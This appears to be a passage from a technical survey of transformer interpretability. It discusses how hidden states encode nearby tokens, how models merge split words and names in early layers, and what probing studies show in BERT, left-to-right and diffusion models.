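One can also measure how much of a vector depends on distant text without decoding any tokens. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took prompts from the Pile and recorded the hidden states at each layer. They cut each prompt down to its last few tokens, ran the model again, and compared the two vectors for the same token. Before computing cosine similarity, they subtracted the mean vector over all tokens, because a component shared by all tokens would make any two vectors look alike.

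The team expected the first 10–20% of the layers to process mostly nearby text. When the text was cut to its last five tokens, vectors in the early layers stayed much closer to those from the full text than vectors in later layers did. Similarity fell fairly steadily from layer 0 to layer 10, then levelled off, with a small rise at the last layer. But even in the early layers it was not close to 1, and keeping ten tokens usually didn't change that. The team calls this a soft specialization.

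The team also cut prompts down to the current token and a start marker, to test the simpler explanation that the current token's embedding dominates every early vector and cutting the context therefore hardly matters. Keeping five tokens gave a much higher similarity than keeping one, even after the first layer, so the four tokens before the current one must contribute a good deal from the start.

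After the first layer, with ten tokens of context, similarity was extremely high for tokens made of letters other than 23 hand-picked common words, notably lower for those words, and lower still for punctuation. The team guesses that word fragments have to merge with their neighbours before the model can do much else with them, whereas a comma or "the" can take in distant text right away. Commas may also summarize the clause before them, which is often longer than ten tokens. This fits the token-level results, in which pieces of words and names follow a distinct pattern through the early layers.

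A high cosine similarity doesn't rule out readable copies of tokens from outside the window. At a cosine of 0.9, the vector from the shortened text accounts for $0.9^2=81\%$ of the original vector's squared length, which leaves 19%. By the estimate for random vectors, a copy in Llama-2-7b needs only about 0.5% to be readable, so the remaining 19% could contain several. Shortening the text also gives the token an earlier position, which might lower the similarity on its own.

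### What persists over long stretches

Another test follows a single direction of the residual stream along a text. Projecting the vector at every position onto that direction gives a series of numbers, and the direction's timescale is the lag at which the series stops resembling itself. On 5,000 web documents of 1,024 tokens each, most directions in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where vectors have 2,304 entries, have a timescale of one token; the 90th percentile is one token both for 512 random directions and for the 256 directions of highest variance.

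A search for the most persistent directions finds a small group that behaves very differently. The 90th percentile timescale among the 256 directions found is 17 tokens, and about 31 directions account for 80% of the persistence above the random level. Random mixtures of those 31 have a median timescale of 25 tokens. Shuffling the tokens within each document lowers the 90th percentile from 17 to 1, so the persistence depends on the order of the text, not just on which words a document uses.

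On inspection, these directions mostly track properties of the whole page, such as its register, subject, formatting and website template. The labels are based on a few examples, and the results cover only one layer of one model on one collection of web text.

The method could not have found copies of individual tokens, because a direction that encodes the preceding token changes value at nearly every step, as does one that encodes the token three or ten places back. A vector could therefore hold the last ten tokens perfectly and have no persistent direction. The slow directions add a second kind of memory, for the type of text rather than its wording. Zhao and colleagues' decoder still recovered roughly this information from 256-token passages, when hardly any pairs of neighbouring tokens matched.

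## How groups of tokens are merged into one representation

In early layers, probes stop being able to recover the pieces of a name from the vector at its last token. The model has to combine the pieces into one meaning in these same layers. It has to do the same for words split into several tokens. For example, Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. All four pieces are available only at "astern", so the vector there has to represent the whole word. Researchers call this merging detokenization.

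When "northeastern" is split into the tokens "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", attention heads in the early layers first copy information about "n", "ort" and "he" into the vector at "astern". The MLP then receives the sum of these copies and the embedding of "astern", and for this combination it adds a vector that represents the whole word.

### Why a sum of the pieces is not enough

Nobody could work out the meaning of "patrolling" from its tokens "pat" and "rolling", as Feucht and colleagues point out, or that of "break a leg" from "break" and "leg". A vector that merely adds up the pieces has the same limitation. Suppose that each token of a two-word phrase makes a fixed contribution to the vector at the second word. Any weighted sum $s$ of the vector's entries then splits into a part from the first word and a part from the second, so that

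$$s(\text{hot dog})+s(\text{old day})=s(\text{hot day})+s(\text{old dog})$$

Let $s$ measure whether the phrase names a food. It should be 1 for "hot dog" and 0 for "hot day" and "old dog", but then the equation forces it to be −1 for "old day".

An MLP neuron avoids this with a threshold. Like the earlier "New York" unit, a neuron for "hot dog" can stay off unless both words are present. Its output weights can then add a vector for the sausage without also adding it for "hot day" or "old dog".

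### Neurons that respond to many phrases

The 32,000 tokens of Llama-2-7b form about a billion ordered pairs, far more than the number of neurons in a model. Pythia 6.9B, for example, has about 524,000 neurons across all its MLPs. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined how the Pythia models handle compounds such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose words have different meanings when separate. For each of 21 compounds, they searched for neurons that respond to the compound but not to either word in other contexts. They found many that made this distinction almost perfectly.

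On a wider range of text, these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the second layer of Pythia 70M responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Across ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to a piece of German words that begin with "Schönhe". A single neuron of this kind can't identify a phrase, but several together can. The summed activation of three neurons in one layer separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination in the data.

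Using a few shared neurons for many phrases is a form of superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. As an invented example, suppose each of the three neurons responds with strength 2 to "social security" and up to 4 to its other phrases, and no other phrase activates more than one of them. The sum is then 6 for "social security" and at most 4 for anything else. This works because only one pair of tokens can end at any position, so two different two-token phrases can't occur there at once. If they could, their strengths might add up to 8 and cause a false detection. It also helps that phrases are either present or absent. Interference would be a bigger problem for a feature that varies in degree, because a weak true signal looks the same as interference.

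Such neurons need a high threshold so that they stay off until several inputs are active together. They should therefore have large input weights and a large negative constant, a scaled-up version of the −1.5 in the "New York" unit. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mostly in the first quarter of the layers.

Larger models also seem to have more neurons dedicated to particular phrases. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They looked for neurons for which at most 50 three-token sequences account for at least 95% of activations, and which activate at least 95% of the time when one of those sequences occurs. Larger models have more of these neurons, and the number of sequences covered rises sharply at 30 billion parameters. Each layer mostly covers sequences that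 the layers below don't. Some of these neurons may respond to a single rare token rather than a phrase, because such a neuron would also qualify if the token occurred in no more than 50 contexts in the sample of about five million tokens.

### How attention selects the pieces

A head that always copied the previous token would bring "he" to "astern" automatically. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, attention is more selective than that, as Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found without running any text through the model. The vectors that enter this layer are just a token embedding plus a position vector, so the attention score between two positions can be multiplied out into separate terms. One of them depends on the two tokens, apart from the normalization factors $\sigma$:

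$$\frac{e_i\,W_{QK}\,e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the embeddings of the current and earlier tokens, and $W_{QK}$ is the product of the head's query and key matrices. When the current token is "iens", head 7 gives its highest value among all 50,257 tokens to "sap" and its second highest to "Al", which combine with "iens" to form "sapiens" and "Aliens".

To test this for the whole vocabulary, Kamoda and colleagues compared the term with counts of token pairs in web text. They report the AUROC, which is roughly the probability that a token that precedes the current one scores higher than a token that doesn't, so chance is 0.5. Head 7 reached 0.88 on average, while head 1, which favours earlier occurrences of the current token, reached 0.40. Two further terms depend on position and together favour nearby tokens. A head like head 7 therefore attends most to nearby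 tokens that are likely to belong with the current one.

This selection is non-linear because the score multiplies the two embeddings. But it changes only how strongly a copy of "sap" arrives at "iens", not what the copy contains, so an MLP still has to turn the two pieces into a word. The analysis does not explain what switches the mechanism off when a word is a single token.

### The Word Factory experiments

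Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the merging by intervening in twelve models. They took words the tokenizer keeps whole, such as "poor", and fed them to the model in two pieces, "po" and "or". If the merging works, the vector at "or" should be close to the one the model computes for the single token "poor". Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between these two vectors at the second-to-last layer (layer 30 in Llama-2-7b, counting from 0).

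Canonicity varies widely. It is 0.91 for "po" plus "or", but only 0.48 for "err" plus "or". When Llama-2-7b receives "advanced" as "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". The model's top prediction matches the one for the whole word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

For the main experiments, Busigin and Pinter paired a successful split with a failed one. They replaced a single component's output at the last piece in the failed run with its output from the successful run, and measured how much of the gap to the successful word this closed. In pairs such as "po" plus "or" and "err" plus "or", the last piece is the same, so the difference has to come through attention. Replacing the attention output of layer 1, the second layer, closed 53% of the gap. The same replacement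 in layer 0 had no effect, and later layers added little.

In pairs such as "fo" plus "lder" and "fo" plus "od", attention brings nearly the same information from "fo" in both runs, and replacing the attention output closed only 1% of the gap. Replacing the layer-1 MLP's output closed 53%. Part of this effect may come from the identity of the last piece, because an MLP's output at "lder" would carry some information about "lder" even without merging. But the MLPs in other layers also process "lder", and replacing their outputs did not produce a meaningful reconstruction.

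Attention brings a weak signal from the first piece. Three heads account for most of it, and together they close 39% of the gap. The vectors they write have an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word, though this is more than three times the typical overlap between random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. The signal matters far more inside a word than between words. When Busigin and Pinter ran the same kind of experiment on ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", replacing the attention output closed 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

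#### Longer words and other models

Busigin and Pinter compared pairs of words that differ only in their first piece. For words in more than two pieces, they replaced the whole vector at the last piece, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. The ranges below cover six models with rotary encoding, five that add a learned vector for each position, and BLOOM-7B1, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

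| Position encoding | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary (GPT-J, Pythia, Llama 2, Gemma 2) | layers 1–3 | layers 2–5 | layers 5–6 |
| Distance penalty (BLOOM) | layer 5 | layer 10 | layer 17 |
| Learned vectors (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT) | layers 5–10 | layers 8–14 | layers 11–17 |

Width, depth, number of parameters and training text don't separate the two main groups. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with rotary encoding can find the previous position in one step, whereas models with learned vectors must first compute relative position. They haven't tested this, but it agrees with other researchers' findings in GPT-2 Small, where a precise previous-token head appears only in the fifth layer and depends on rougher heads below it.

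In Llama-2-7b, even words split into six pieces reach the 80% mark by layer 6. The pieces between the first and last pass information along. When Busigin and Pinter overwrote the vectors at these positions with those from the failed run, canonicity at the last piece dropped by up to 9% for words in three pieces and 21% for words in five. Each position matters for two or three layers, and the next one takes over about a layer later. Overwriting all of them at once lowered canonicity by 1.4 to 1.6 times the sum of the separate effects, so they seem to carry partly redundant information.

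#### What the layer numbers mean

The 80% mark comes from replacing the whole vector, which tests only whether the vector contains enough information about the first piece for the remaining layers to complete the computation. A vector with a plain copy of the first piece and no representation of the word could pass. The evidence for an early merger comes from switching off single MLPs at the last piece. Removing the layer-1 MLP lowers canonicity for successful splits from 0.95 to 0.78, and removing the layer-0 MLP has a similar effect. Beyond layer 3, removing any one MLP makes little difference.

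Busigin and Pinter also argue that the MLP does not look up stored words. They multiplied the output of the layer-1 MLP by factors from 0 to 4 and found that canonicity rose up to a factor of 1 and then declined, with no sudden step. But they scaled the MLP's output rather than its input, and scaling a looked-up vector would also produce a smooth curve. A better test would scale the signal from attention and check whether the MLP's output changes suddenly.

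A linear readout predicts early on whether a split will succeed. Busigin and Pinter subtracted the average vector of failed splits from that of successful ones and scored new splits by their projection onto this difference. After layer 2 of Llama-2-7b, the AUROC was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. Across the twelve models, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. The evaluation included only the best and worst fifths of the splits, which makes the task easier than predicting success for every word.

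The largest limitation is that the experiments exclude words like "northeastern", which have no single token to serve as a reference. The splits they use are also unusual. A tokenizer that keeps "poor" whole almost never produces "po" and "or", so the model had little chance to learn neurons for this pair. Neurons for particular combinations could matter more for words that the tokenizer always splits.

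### Recovering the word from its last piece

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, ran naturally split words through Llama-2-7b, each with the 100 tokens before it, and saved the vector at the word's last piece. They then put this vector in place of a word's embedding in a new prompt, where the model's task was to repeat that word twice. The new prompt contained no other trace of the original word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out all the tokens of the original word in 64% of cases. For 77.4% of words, a vector from at least one layer worked. The other 22.6% may not have a merged representation, or the model may have failed to use one inserted in an unfamiliar place.

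Kaplan and colleagues ran a simpler test, in which they split single-token words into two to five pieces. At each layer, they compared the vector at the last piece with all input embeddings. Around layer 15, the nearest embedding was the whole word's in more than 80% of cases. For misspelled words, about 40% matched the correct word.

The vector might match a word only because the word's pieces often occur together. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues made non-words by recombining pieces from 10,000 real words, keeping beginnings at the beginning and endings at the end. They classified each vector as word or non-word by its four nearest neighbours. At the last piece, accuracy rose between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% at layer 13. At the second-to-last piece of longer words, where the word is still incomplete, accuracy reached only 61%.

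They also looked for the source of the word's representation. For 85% of the words they evaluated, the word could be read from the hidden state after an MLP had added a vector that promotes the whole word. The last piece of a split word attends more to the preceding tokens than a single-token word does in layers 1 and 2, and less in later layers.

The results for Llama-2-7b fit together in time, although the studies may number layers slightly differently.

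| Layer | At the last piece of a word or name | Study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attention brings in the first of two pieces, and the MLP combines them | Busigin and Pinter |
| 2–6 | Real words and recombined pieces become distinguishable | Kaplan and colleagues |
| 5–7 | The model can repeat most split words from this vector alone | Kaplan and colleagues |
| about 10 | Probes have lost many of the pieces of names | Feucht and colleagues |
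| about 15 | Artificially split words most closely match the embedding of the whole word | Kaplan and colleagues |

### What happens to the pieces

Feucht and colleagues suggest that the representation of *Star Wars* may overwrite the tokens "Star" and "Wars". But layers only add to the residual stream, so adding a vector for the film doesn't remove the existing copy of "Star". A probe for "Star" would fail only if later updates also canceled or obscured that copy.

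#### Active removal

The best evidence for cancellation comes from Voita and colleagues' work on OPT. They identified neurons that respond to between one and five tokens regardless of context, usually variants of one word. OPT-66B has 5,351 of them. To interpret what a neuron adds to the residual stream, they multiplied its output weights by the model's output matrix. A neuron for "school" raises the scores of "girl", "boy" and "district", as expected in a network that predicts the next word. It also lowers the scores of "school" and "schools". More than 80% of these neurons lower the scores of the tokens that activate them.

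Neurons that write against the current token may be deleting it, but their output would also discourage the model from predicting the same word twice in a row. They don't fully explain erasure, because the published examples respond to common words such as "title" and "weather", whereas the sharp drop occurs at the ends of names and split words. Probes also get worse at recovering the tokens before the current one. Cancelling a copy of "Star" at "Wars" would require a neuron that writes against the copy that a previous-token head leaves there. Suppressing the current token could explain its gradual decline in ordinary text better than the sudden loss of "Star".

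#### Burial

Kaplan and colleagues describe the word's vector as entering the residual stream until it takes over the hidden state, which would mean that it outweighs the copy of the original token. By the estimate for random vectors, a copy in Llama-2-7b stays readable as long as it makes up at least 0.5% of the hidden state's squared length. If "Star" started at 5%, the squared length would have to grow tenfold, and the length itself about threefold, before the copy became unreadable. This growth would also have to occur mainly at the ends of names, because other tokens show no comparable drop. MLPs add a great deal at those positions, but whether they add this much is an open question.

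Less growth would be enough to cause a probe error if the new content resembled another token. If the vector for "ca" plus "ts" is closest to the embedding of "cats", a probe for the current token might well predict "cats" instead of "ts". "Northeastern" has no token of its own, but its vector could resemble that of a related token such as "northern".

The merged vector of a successful split could still contain the pieces, despite its high canonicity. If the vector for "po" followed by "or" were identical to the one for the single token "poor", it would hold no trace of the pieces, because the single token never contained them. At a cosine similarity of 0.95, however, about 10% of the merged vector's squared length lies outside the direction of the single-token vector, which is enough for several readable copies of the pieces.

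#### Recoding

The model often keeps the information in another form, whatever happens to the old copies. It can spell out most split words from one vector at layers 5 to 7, close to the depth at which probes can no longer recover the pieces. Rizwan and colleagues found that the current token becomes partly readable again after the middle of the network, which also suggests that it survives in some form. In a left-to-right model, earlier positions can at best predict that token, so most of the recovered information must have stayed in the token's own vector.

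The new representation can lose details, though. When the vector for a misspelled word moves towards the correct word, it no longer represents the typing error. The same happens with a surname that the model later writes out with the person's initials.

A general probe could miss the new form simply because its training data lacked examples. The typical token sequence from a name never appeared in the text used to train Feucht and colleagues' probes, so if each name has its own code, the probes could not have learned the code for a typical name.

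#### Telling the explanations apart

Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers could follow the old copy exactly. They would take the weights $w_v$ with which the layer-1 probe recognizes the token "Star" and apply them to the vector at "Wars" in later layers:

$$w_v\cdot h_t^{(9)}=w_v\cdot h_t^{(1)}+\sum_{\ell=2}^{9}w_v\cdot\big(a_t^{(\ell)}+m_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

If the model removes the copy, the sum on the right should be clearly negative for "Star" and much less negative for other tokens. The individual terms would show which heads and MLPs are responsible, and switching those off should make the token readable again. If later updates leave the copy in place but obscure it, the sum should stay near zero for "Star" while the scores of wrong tokens rise or spread out.

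Recoding needs a different test. Researchers could train a probe only on the ends of names and check whether it recovers the pieces of names outside its training data. If it does, names share a common code. If it succeeds only on names from its training data, each name probably has its own code. Researchers could also use Kaplan and colleagues' repetition prompt to compare how far probe accuracy drops for the 77.4% of split words that the model can repeat and the 22.6% that it can't. If the pieces become unreadable because the model has merged them into a word, the drop should be larger for the words it can repeat. A similar drop in both groups would suggest a cause that doesn't depend on successful merging.

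## What probes recover in bidirectional models

A left-to-right model can combine the pieces of "northeastern" only at "astern", the last of its four tokens. In a bidirectional model given the same tokens, all four positions could gather all the pieces, and each vector could also hold copies of the words on both sides. Researchers made most of the relevant measurements in 2019 and 2020, using the 12-layer BERT-Base and other models of that period. These results are old by current standards, but no later work seems to have repeated them on newer models.

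### What masked training rewards

BERT's training picks 15% of the tokens in a text at random and scores the model only at those positions. It replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. The model has to predict the original token in all three cases. BERT therefore uses the top vector at a position to predict the token at that position, whereas GPT-2 and Llama use it to predict the next token.

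If a position picked for prediction is not masked, its token is equally likely to be the original or a random replacement. Repeating that token would be wrong half the time, so checking each token against its neighbours should reduce the training loss even where nothing is masked. After the last layer, no other position can use the copies of neighbouring tokens held at this one. Those copies should therefore become harder to read towards the last layer, while the current token should stay readable.

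### The current token in BERT-Base

Brunner and colleagues ran their 408 sentence pairs through BERT-Base and collected vectors for 21,723 tokens at each layer. With a linear map and their nearest-neighbour readout, they recovered 93% of the current tokens at the last layer, against a chance level of 1.7%. A map with a hidden layer did almost equally well when they measured closeness by cosine, so the remaining errors don't seem to come from using a linear map.

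Without a trained map, the hidden states stay close to their own input embeddings up to layer 4, and then the share of correct matches falls steadily. The upper layers thus still encode the token's identity, but in a form that no longer matches the input embedding directly. Cosine distance worked better than Euclidean distance for this matching, and Brunner and colleagues conjecture that BERT stores identity mainly in a vector's direction.

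They also applied the map from one layer to the vectors of the others. The map trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12. The map trained on layer 12 recovered 94% there and did even better on nearly every earlier layer. This is probably because the vectors accumulate context from layer to layer. Layer 1 vectors contain little context, so a map trained on them doesn't learn to ignore it and makes more errors on later layers. A map trained on layer 12 learns to ignore a great deal of context, so it still works on layers that contain less. If so, the directions that identify the token in the last layer already identify it in the early layers.

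Even the map from layer 11 does much worse at layer 12. Brunner and colleagues attribute this to BERT's training to judge whether one passage follows another, which uses only the start marker's last-layer vector. But training to predict masked tokens could have a similar effect, since it also uses only the last layer.

### Neighbours on either side

Brunner and colleagues also trained the same kinds of map to recover neighbouring input tokens, at offsets −3 to −1 and +1 to +3. These tokens were recoverable to some extent, but much less so than the current one, and recovery worsened with both distance and depth. Limited capacity can't explain the difference, because the current token and its six neighbours are far fewer than the 37 tokens that BERT-Base could hold by the estimate for random vectors.

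The decline with distance also makes it unlikely that the maps relied mainly on position. Position 14 should be about as easy to work out from position 17 as position 16 is, but the token three places away was harder to recover than the adjacent one.

Brunner and colleagues found different curves for left and right neighbours, and conclude that BERT treats left and right context differently, although its training treats both sides alike. They don't state in the text which side is easier to recover. The Stanford students found a much larger advantage for earlier tokens, but their labels may be off by one position, so their result can't show which side is easier.

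Some of the difference may come from English rather than BERT. Over a long text, the current token leaves as much uncertainty about its predecessor as about its successor, because

$$H(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)=H(x_{t-1},x_t)-H(x_t)=H(x_{t+1}\mid x_t)$$

But a probe can guess one side correctly more often even when both sides are equally uncertain. Suppose "the" is always followed by one of ten equally common nouns, and these nouns appear only after "the". A probe that sees only the current word can then always guess the word before one of these nouns, but it can guess the noun after "the" only one time in ten. English often puts short, common words before nouns, so a probe could recover words on the left more accurately even if BERT copied both sides equally well. An embedding-layer baseline for each side would separate the effect of copying from that of how predictable the neighboring words are.

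### How a token can contribute little and stay readable

A readable token need not make up much of the vector. Brunner and colleagues measured how strongly each input embedding $x_i$ influences the hidden state $h_j^{(\ell)}$ by taking the size of the gradient and dividing by the total over all inputs:

$$c_{i,j}^{(\ell)}=\frac{\left\|\partial h_j^{(\ell)}/\partial x_i\right\|}{\sum_k\left\|\partial h_j^{(\ell)}/\partial x_k\right\|}$$

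The median share of a position's own token is 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the first three layers, the position's own token always contributes the most. Another token contributes more in 18% of cases at layer 6 and in 30% in the last two layers. Yet the linear map misidentifies only about 7% of the tokens at the last layer.

The other 89.3% is spread over many tokens. With 58 tokens in the input, each of the other 57 contributes 1.6% on average, about a seventh as much as the position's own token. If each contribution were a vector of proportional length, all at right angles to one another, the position's own token would make up 45% of the squared length:

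$$\frac{0.107^2}{0.107^2+57\,(0.893/57)^2}\approx 0.45$$

If one other token contributed 20%, almost twice as much, the share would still be 19%. The estimate for random vectors implies that a copy in BERT-Base needs only 2.7% to stand out from the whole vocabulary and about 1% to stand out from 58 candidates. The larger contributor also doesn't cause errors in the map's output, as long as attention writes it along directions other than those that carry the current token.

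This calculation treats gradients as if they measured copying. A gradient measures how far the hidden state moves when an embedding changes slightly, so it also counts influence that doesn't identify the token, such as a word's effect on how much attention another word receives. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* instead replaces whole tokens with similar ones in 500 BERT inputs. This 2025 paper reports that the size of the resulting shift varies more in deeper layers, so a median for each layer may hide large differences between tokens.

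By the gradient measure, the context in a vector is mostly local. Adjacent tokens contribute more than any others at the first, middle and last layers. Their share is largest in the early layers, while the share from tokens more than ten places away is largest in deeper layers. In one example, "long" in "long-term" gets most of its context from "term", little from the hyphen, and some from the same expression in the second sentence of the pair. The start marker is an exception, because its context comes mainly from around the boundary between the two sentences, which makes sense for judging whether one follows the other. Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs keep more of their own contribution through to the last layer than determiners and prepositions do.

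### Properties of neighbouring words

A vector may reveal that a neighbouring noun is plural without revealing which noun it is. In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger tested separately for a neighbouring word's properties and its identity, using BERT-Base, ELMo and the original GPT, a left-to-right model with 12 layers. Their sentences all had the form "The lawyer questioned the judge". For nouns, the probes predicted number, gender and animacy. For verbs, they predicted tense, whether the verb described a change or a state, and whether it allowed pairs like "the warden melted the ice" and "the ice melted".

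Each task had two possible answers, 4,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences. The probes read the final layer of each model and had one hidden layer of 1,024 units, so their scores measure non-linear readability. Probes on static word vectors scored at chance for every word except the one the task asked about, so the surrounding words didn't reveal the answer.

The next table summarizes what the probes recovered about the subject of the sentence, in this example "lawyer".

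| Information about the subject | BERT | ELMo | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Strong at all words, weaker at the object noun | Strong at all words, weaker at the object noun | Near-perfect from the subject onwards |
| Gender | Near-perfect at the subject, about 75% elsewhere | Weak at the subject and the word before it, strong from the verb onwards | Near-perfect from the subject onwards |
| Animacy | Mostly strong, weaker at the object noun | Strong, weaker at the object noun | Strong after the subject, weaker at the subject itself |
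| Which of 30 nouns | Strong throughout the sentence | Falls sharply at the determiners and the object noun | Strong from the subject onwards, highest at the second "the" |

GPT's scores before the subject were at chance because a left-to-right model has not yet read the subject at those positions. Its vector at the object noun revealed more about the subject than about the object. This fits its training, because the top vector there is used to predict what follows the object, and the object's own properties may matter little for that. BERT and ELMo recovered the object's number well from most of the sentence. Verb properties were generally harder to recover than noun properties, although GPT encoded the verb better than the object.

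#### The effect of distance

To separate distance from grammatical role, Klafka and Ettinger lengthened the sentences, as in "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge". Here the verb is four words after the subject instead of one, and the object noun is nine words after it instead of three. The patterns stayed much the same. The main exception was that ELMo's object-noun vector lost much of its information about the subject's number.

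The additions may have made part of the test easier. In the example, "was" marks the subject as singular, while "who" and "hungry" suggest that it is animate. A vector at a later position could encode both properties based on these nearer words. Nothing in the added clause reveals gender, so gender is a cleaner test, and GPT still encoded it consistently after the subject.

#### Properties and identity

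Probes were much less accurate at identifying the subject among 30 nouns than at determining its properties. Their accuracy was far above the chance level of 3.3% but well below 100%, even in BERT. Part of the gap comes from the number of choices, since specifying a yes-or-no property takes at most one bit and specifying one of 30 nouns takes almost five. But the probes can't have reached near-perfect accuracy on number just by identifying the noun. A probe that identified the noun in a hypothetical 60% of cases and guessed in the rest would get the number right only 80% of the time. The vectors probably encode number in a form that many nouns share.

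*A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) trains linear probes to identify which of four sentence constructions a word comes from. At layer 1 the probes are near chance (25%), but from layer 2 onwards they are right more than 90% of the time at the subject, verb, object, determiner and start marker. A probe can therefore read the sentence's construction from the vector at the determiner, but its accuracy doesn't show that the vector identifies any of the other words.

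Probes can recover several words from some single vectors. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), linear probes recover the subject, verb and object of a simple sentence from its embedding with high accuracy. But a sentence embedding has to represent the whole sentence, whereas BERT has a separate vector for each token.

### The same network under three training objectives

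BERT and GPT differ in training text and objective as well as reading direction, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Voita and colleagues trained the same six-layer architecture on the same data with three objectives: predicting the next token, restoring masked tokens, and translating. They repeated the experiments with other languages, amounts of data and random initializations. The translation encoder attends in both directions, like the masked model, but isn't trained to restore tokens, so it can help separate the effect of masked training from the effect of bidirectional attention.

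| Objective | Context | Purpose of the top vector | Information about the current token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | Left only | Predict the next token | Falls from layer to layer |
| Masked tokens | Both sides | Restore the token at this position | Falls, then recovers in the top two layers |
| Translation | Both sides | Inform the network that writes the translation | Falls much less sharply |

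Voita and colleagues estimated the information about the current token using five million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens. They grouped the vectors at each layer into 10,000 clusters and computed the mutual information between a token and its vector's cluster. The estimate would be highest if every cluster contained occurrences of only one token.

This estimator ignores all but the most frequent tokens, so it can't show what happens to rare pieces of names. Voita and colleagues note that mutual information is hard to estimate from finite samples when vectors have many dimensions. Clustering also discards differences within each cluster. The clusters follow the directions along which the vectors vary most, but a copy of the token can be readable without being one of the larger sources of variation. At 512 dimensions and a vocabulary of 32,000, a copy needs only about 4% of the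 vector's squared length to be readable. A drop in the estimate therefore shows that the vectors no longer group mainly by token, but a linear map might still recover the token.

#### Losing and rebuilding the token

Voita and colleagues interpret the masked model's curve as two stages. The lower layers gather context and partly lose the token's identity, and the top layers reconstruct it using information from other positions. Results at positions where a random token replaced the original support this interpretation. At these positions, information about the replacement decreases through the layers while information about the original increases. The original token is not in the input, so the information about it must come from its context.

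Where the token is unchanged, the recovery could also come from the top layers amplifying a small component of the vector that had kept the token's identity. This is plausible because Brunner and colleagues' linear readout of BERT declined gradually and still worked for most tokens at every depth. Training a linear probe on the middle layers of Voita and colleagues' masked model would show whether the token had become unreadable there.

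The translation encoder shows no such recovery, so attending to tokens on both sides is not enough to produce it. Training the model to restore tokens is the more likely cause.

#### Neighbours and rare tokens

In a separate test, Voita and colleagues took 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 words and checked whether the most similar vectors of the same word also had the same neighbouring tokens. In the left-to-right model, similarity depended less and less with depth on the token to the left, and more and more on the token to the right, which the model was predicting. In the masked model, neighbours mattered most at layer 2 and less in later layers. This fits the decline with depth in BERT and suggests that copying starts early in both models.

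The results for grammar show the same pattern. Voita and colleagues labelled each word with the kinds of phrases it combines with on its left and right. The left-to-right model first gained information about the left part of the label, then lost it as it gained information about the right part.

Voita and colleagues also tested how corrupted input affects a model's use of rare tokens. They measured a token's influence by stopping other positions from attending to it in one layer and recording how much those positions' vectors changed. Rare tokens had an extreme influence in every layer of the left-to-right model and in the first layer of the translation encoder, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. The extreme influence disappeared when they retrained the first two models with 10% of input tokens replaced at random. This difference therefore comes from training on unreliable input,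 not from reading direction. Such training discourages a model from relying heavily on a rare token before the context has confirmed it.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because they trained the masked model for a million steps and stopped the others once they had converged.

### Newer encoders and diffusion models

For newer models, the closest measurements concern only the current token. Rizwan and colleagues included KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, a text-embedding model whose developers replaced Gemma 3's left-to-right attention with bidirectional attention. It shows a similar mid-depth valley, so the valley doesn't require a left-to-right mask at the time of measurement, though it may still result from Gemma 3's original training.

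*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for this kind of inheritance in diffusion language models, which start from a text of mask symbols and fill them in over several steps, with attention in both directions. It compares the left-to-right Qwen2.5 with two diffusion models: LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, and Dream-7B, which began as a copy of Qwen2.5. In LLaDA's first 13 layers, the vectors before and after a layer have a cosine similarity above 0.95. Qwen2.5 and Dream-7B lack this plateau and closely resemble each other, despite Dream-7B's later diffusion training.

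LLaDA's early layers also seem partly redundant. The model kept 94% of its score on grade-school mathematics problems without six of its layers, while Qwen2.5 kept only 42% without four. But high similarity between layers doesn't rule out copying from neighbouring tokens, because even at a cosine similarity of 0.95, a layer can add several readable copies to a vector as wide as Llama-2-7b's.

Other studies of diffusion models read out the token at the position itself. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the output matrix to intermediate layers to test how early each position's final token appears. In a small check on LLaDA, *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses linear probes to recover the general class of a masked token. The probes do much better when 10% of the tokens are masked than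 when 90% are. The input at a masked position doesn't identify the missing token, so the probe depends on information that attention brings in from visible tokens.

A neighbour probe on a diffusion model would have to account for the same variation. When 10% of the tokens are masked at random, the token at offset −1 is visible about nine times in ten, so a correct answer can come from copying. At 90% masking, that token is usually hidden, and the probe would mostly measure the model's prediction of it. Scoring visible and hidden neighbours separately would distinguish copying from prediction.

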